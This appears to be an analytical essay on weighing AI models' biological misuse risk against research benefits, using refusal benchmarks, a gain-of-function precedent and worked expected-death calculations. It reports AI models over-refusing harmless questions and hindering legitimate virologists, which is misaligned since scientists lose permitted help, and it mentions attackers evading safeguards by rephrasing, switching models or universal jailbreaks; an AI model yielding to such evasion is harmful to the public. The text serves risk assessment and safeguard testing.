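Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues call biological research "on balance immensely beneficial" in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, and write that scientists can do almost all of it at minimal risk to society. They want controls aimed narrowly at capabilities that could lead to pandemics. AI is becoming more valuable to this research, since AI systems can now meaningfully help leading scientists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the benefits are uncertain too. *AI for Biologists* (2026) warns that researchers often can't tell when to trust the output of biological models.

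The best measurements of over-refusal come from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 language models on 542 questions written by specialists. Models should refuse 398 of these for ordinary users, because the answers would help with catastrophic misuse or with research that has clear potential for misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects.

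| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The strictest models refused more than a fifth of the harmless questions. Most of those questions were close to dangerous subjects, so virologists would probably notice the refusals far more than plant geneticists, who would notice little. Virologists would be hindered more than the last column shows, because the test counts it as correct to refuse 149 questions about research that legitimate virologists do.

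A model can refuse more hazardous questions while handling harmless ones much as before. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the hazardous questions, up from 45.5% weeks earlier, and its handling of harmless questions had barely changed. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a developer can't measure its safeguards once and assume they will stay the same.

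These refusal rates can't serve as the multiplier s, because the researchers asked each question directly and didn't try to get around refusals. An attacker would rephrase the question or try another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. The better those answers were, the more they weaken a stricter company's safeguards, but the test didn't measure their quality.

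Trusted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI already offer in some form, is the obvious way to reduce the benefits lost to refusals. Marshall and colleagues propose answering verified researchers' questions about dual-use methods, but restricting the most dangerous material to a small, specially vetted group of biosecurity testers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for data, in which approved users run their code on a secure system and can take away only results that have passed a check.

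In Righetti's figures, biologists with doctorates account for only an eighth of the risk that AI adds, although they account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk from lone attackers. A trusted-access scheme that admitted all of them and nobody else would therefore remove about seven-eighths of the added risk, even if identity checks deterred no one.

States are harder to keep out. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic didn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it linked significant dual-use research to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls". Such researchers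 may have real laboratories and credentials, so proof of employment is weak evidence of their intentions.

### A precedent from virus research

The American government has previously tried to weigh small risks of a pandemic against the benefits of research. In October 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research, the kind of work on altered viruses that Fouchier and Lipsitch disagreed about. The National Institutes of Health then paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an analysis, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon presented the analysis to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in January 2016. The board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) includes a panel's replies.

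Gryphon compared the risk of each altered virus with the risk of research on the natural strain, and the benefit of each experiment with what other methods could achieve. It found, for instance, that altering influenza viruses to grow better was the only way to improve vaccine production in the near term, while other methods could supply some of the benefits of other experiments. Applying this approach to an AI model means crediting it only with discoveries that scientists wouldn't have made as soon with other tools.

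Nobody could estimate how often someone would covertly infect a member of the public with a laboratory's virus, so Gryphon calculated that the risk would equal that from accidents if this happened once every 50 to 200 years. A reader can judge whether it happens that often without naming an exact rate.

Gryphon quantified the accident risk but described the benefits in words, so it never subtracted one from the other. Fouchier told the board that weighing the two was "impossible/subjective". Kanta Subbarao of the National Institutes of Health thought Gryphon's analysis understated the risk of not doing the research. A critic on the panel said it judged risks over five years but put no time limit on benefits. The critic also thought it overstated the benefits, partly because most of the people Gryphon had interviewed about them supported the research or worked at institutions that did. AI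 developers face the same difficulty, since the people best able to describe a model's benefits often profit from its release.

Another panel member warned that the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely: a 0.05% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills one million people, or a 0.25% chance of one that kills four million. The average chance is 0.15% and the average toll is 2.5 million, which multiply to 3,750 expected deaths a year. But the expected deaths are 500 under the first possibility and 10,000 under the second, an average of 5,250. As with the steps of an attack chain, multiplying averages gives too low a figure when the factors tend to be high together.

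### Whether small effects cancel out

A model might help an attacker or help someone develop the vaccine that stops an epidemic. Some people conclude that because small effects like these can be harmful or beneficial, they cancel and a developer can ignore them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains when this reasoning works.

Her first example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, changing which children they conceive and so altering history for thousands of years. The actual good and bad consequences are unlikely to cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each of size 1 and equally likely to be good or bad, their sum would on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance would grow with the number of effects.

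The unforeseen effects can still cancel in expectation. Helping the lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. If we give both possibilities the same probability, they lower the expected value of both choices equally, and we can decide based on the effects we foresee.

The philosopher James Lenman objected in 2000 that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half if we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we list ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but replies that some restricted version must be true, because even the statistics of medical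 trials start from neutral assumptions of this kind. The mirror-image stories about the old lady are a clear case where a restricted version applies.

She thinks the reasoning fails when we have specific reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one choice to be much better, other specific reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets prevent malaria deaths, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

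An AI model that helps biologists is similar to the bed nets example. It could help attackers by correcting a novice's mistakes, and it could help defenders by speeding up vaccine research. These mechanisms are different and involve different people, so it would be a coincidence if they were equally strong. Greaves also counts an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite direction, so rarity alone is no reason to leave out an epidemic. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, it is doubtful that effects cancel even in the old lady example, and the paper's argument gives no support for assuming that they cancel for AI.

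When the arguments don't balance, Greaves tentatively suggests using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A liberal rule then permits a choice unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, while a restrictive rule forbids it if some alternative is better at even one.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer has a model that, without safeguards, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 20% in relative terms. The 20% is invented. The other inputs are Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, his average toll of 2.5 million deaths and the roughly $8.3 million per death that his results imply.

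0.15% × 2.5 million × 20% = 750 expected deaths a year

If safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, 75 expected deaths a year remain. The surveyed experts expected a reduction of about that size, but from safeguards and DNA screening together. We can again compare this with $1 billion a year, which is equivalent to about 120 deaths, although the law that the $1 billion comes from concerns single incidents rather than yearly totals.

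| Baseline | Added deaths a year, no safeguards | Added deaths a year, with safeguards | Value with safeguards | Against $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100 | 10 | $83 million | Below |
| 0.15% | 750 | 75 | about $620 million | Below |
| 1.40% | 7,000 | 700 | about $5.8 billion | Above |

The safeguarded model meets the yardstick at Righetti's central estimate of the baseline but fails it once the baseline reaches 0.24%, which is well within his range.

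It also fails if we start from the average of Righetti's simulations, probably 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year. A 20% rise then adds 1,600 to 1,800 deaths a year. With the safeguards, 160 to 180 of those remain, a harm of about $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

The yardstick also leaves out the benefits. Suppose medical research with the model would save 500 lives a year, and that the safeguards would reduce that to 450 by refusing legitimate scientists. These figures are invented too. The next table shows lives saved minus lives lost.

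| Baseline | Withhold the model | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | +400 | +440 |
| 0.15% | 0 | −250 | +375 |
| 1.40% | 0 | −6,500 | −250 |

Releasing with safeguards is better than releasing without them in every row, so the developer should add them whatever the baseline is. The uncertainty affects only the choice between a safeguarded release and no release, and the safeguarded release is better unless the baseline is above 0.9%. Greaves's liberal rule would permit either of these options and forbid an unsafeguarded release. Her restrictive rule would forbid all three options, so it doesn't help a developer who must choose one.

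Trusted access could improve the result. If it restored 40 of the 50 lost lives but let through another 1% of the added risk, it would add 7.5 expected deaths at the central baseline, for a net gain of about 32 lives. The added deaths would outnumber the restored lives only if the baseline were above 0.8%.

The case for release looks stronger here than it did against the $1 billion yardstick because this comparison includes the benefits. A regulator might still prefer a fixed limit, because patients and shareholders gain from the model while everybody bears the risk of an epidemic, and because the developer probably supplied the estimate of 500 lives.

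### What to measure first

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The last two ranges are assumptions.

| Input | Range | Added deaths a year, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02–1.40% | 10 to 700 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 3 to 300 |
| Rise caused by the model | 5–100% | 19 to 375 |
| Added risk removed by safeguards | 99–50% | 7.5 to 375 |

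Any of the four could push the result past 120. The baseline has the widest effect, but nobody can measure it or the death toll before many epidemics have happened. A laboratory trial could in principle measure the rise, but at the success rate in Active Site's trial, detecting a 20% rise would take about 6,000 people in each group.

The safeguards are the best thing to measure, because a red team can test them in weeks or months and the developer can improve them if they perform badly. If they removed 98.3% of the added risk, the model would stay below the yardstick even at a baseline of 1.40%, so the developer would not need to know where in the range the baseline lies. Removing 93.6% would be enough if benefits only had to exceed harm. In the earlier example with a 12-month attack, evading the safeguards would have to take about 8.4 months for them to remove 98.3% of the added risk, compared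 with 6.2 months for 90%.

If safeguards removed 90% of the added risk, the decision would still depend on the baseline, and the required 98.3% is difficult to sustain. Suppose safeguards remove 99% of the added risk while they work, but a universal jailbreak sometimes disables them completely. If the risk rose as soon as they failed, they could be down for only about two and a half days a year and still average 98.3%. Clymer and colleagues' simulation suggests that slow attacks give the developer more time to respond, so the speed of repair deserves as much testing as the safeguards themselves. With a death toll of 10 million, the requirement at the highest baseline would rise to 99.6%.

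### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in this kind of calculation leave a visible sign in the written assessment. The last column shows how each mistake affects the worked example.

| Mistake | Sign | Effect here |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the rise without the baseline | A percentage with no starting figure | "20%" could mean 100 deaths a year or 7,000 |
| Comparing only with the previous model | The starting point moves with each release | Five rises of 20% multiply the risk by 2.5, and each looks like the last |
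| Entering a test score as a risk | A ratio of scores appears where the chance of a completed attack should be | Claude Opus 4's 2.53-fold score on written plans would turn 750 deaths into about 5,700 |
| Treating a non-significant result as zero | No statement of what the study could have detected | A trial the size of Active Site's would miss the 20% rise about 19 times in 20 |
| Using a median as expected harm | No average, or no range | 75 deaths instead of 160 to 180 |
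| Counting refusals as risk removed | A refusal rate with no estimate of evasion time | One shared jailbreak could bring back all 750 deaths |
| Assuming that effects cancel | "It could go either way", with no estimate for either | The net effect of a safeguarded release runs from +440 lives to −250 |
| Counting only the harm | Withholding the model appears to cost nothing | 450 lives a year go unsaved |
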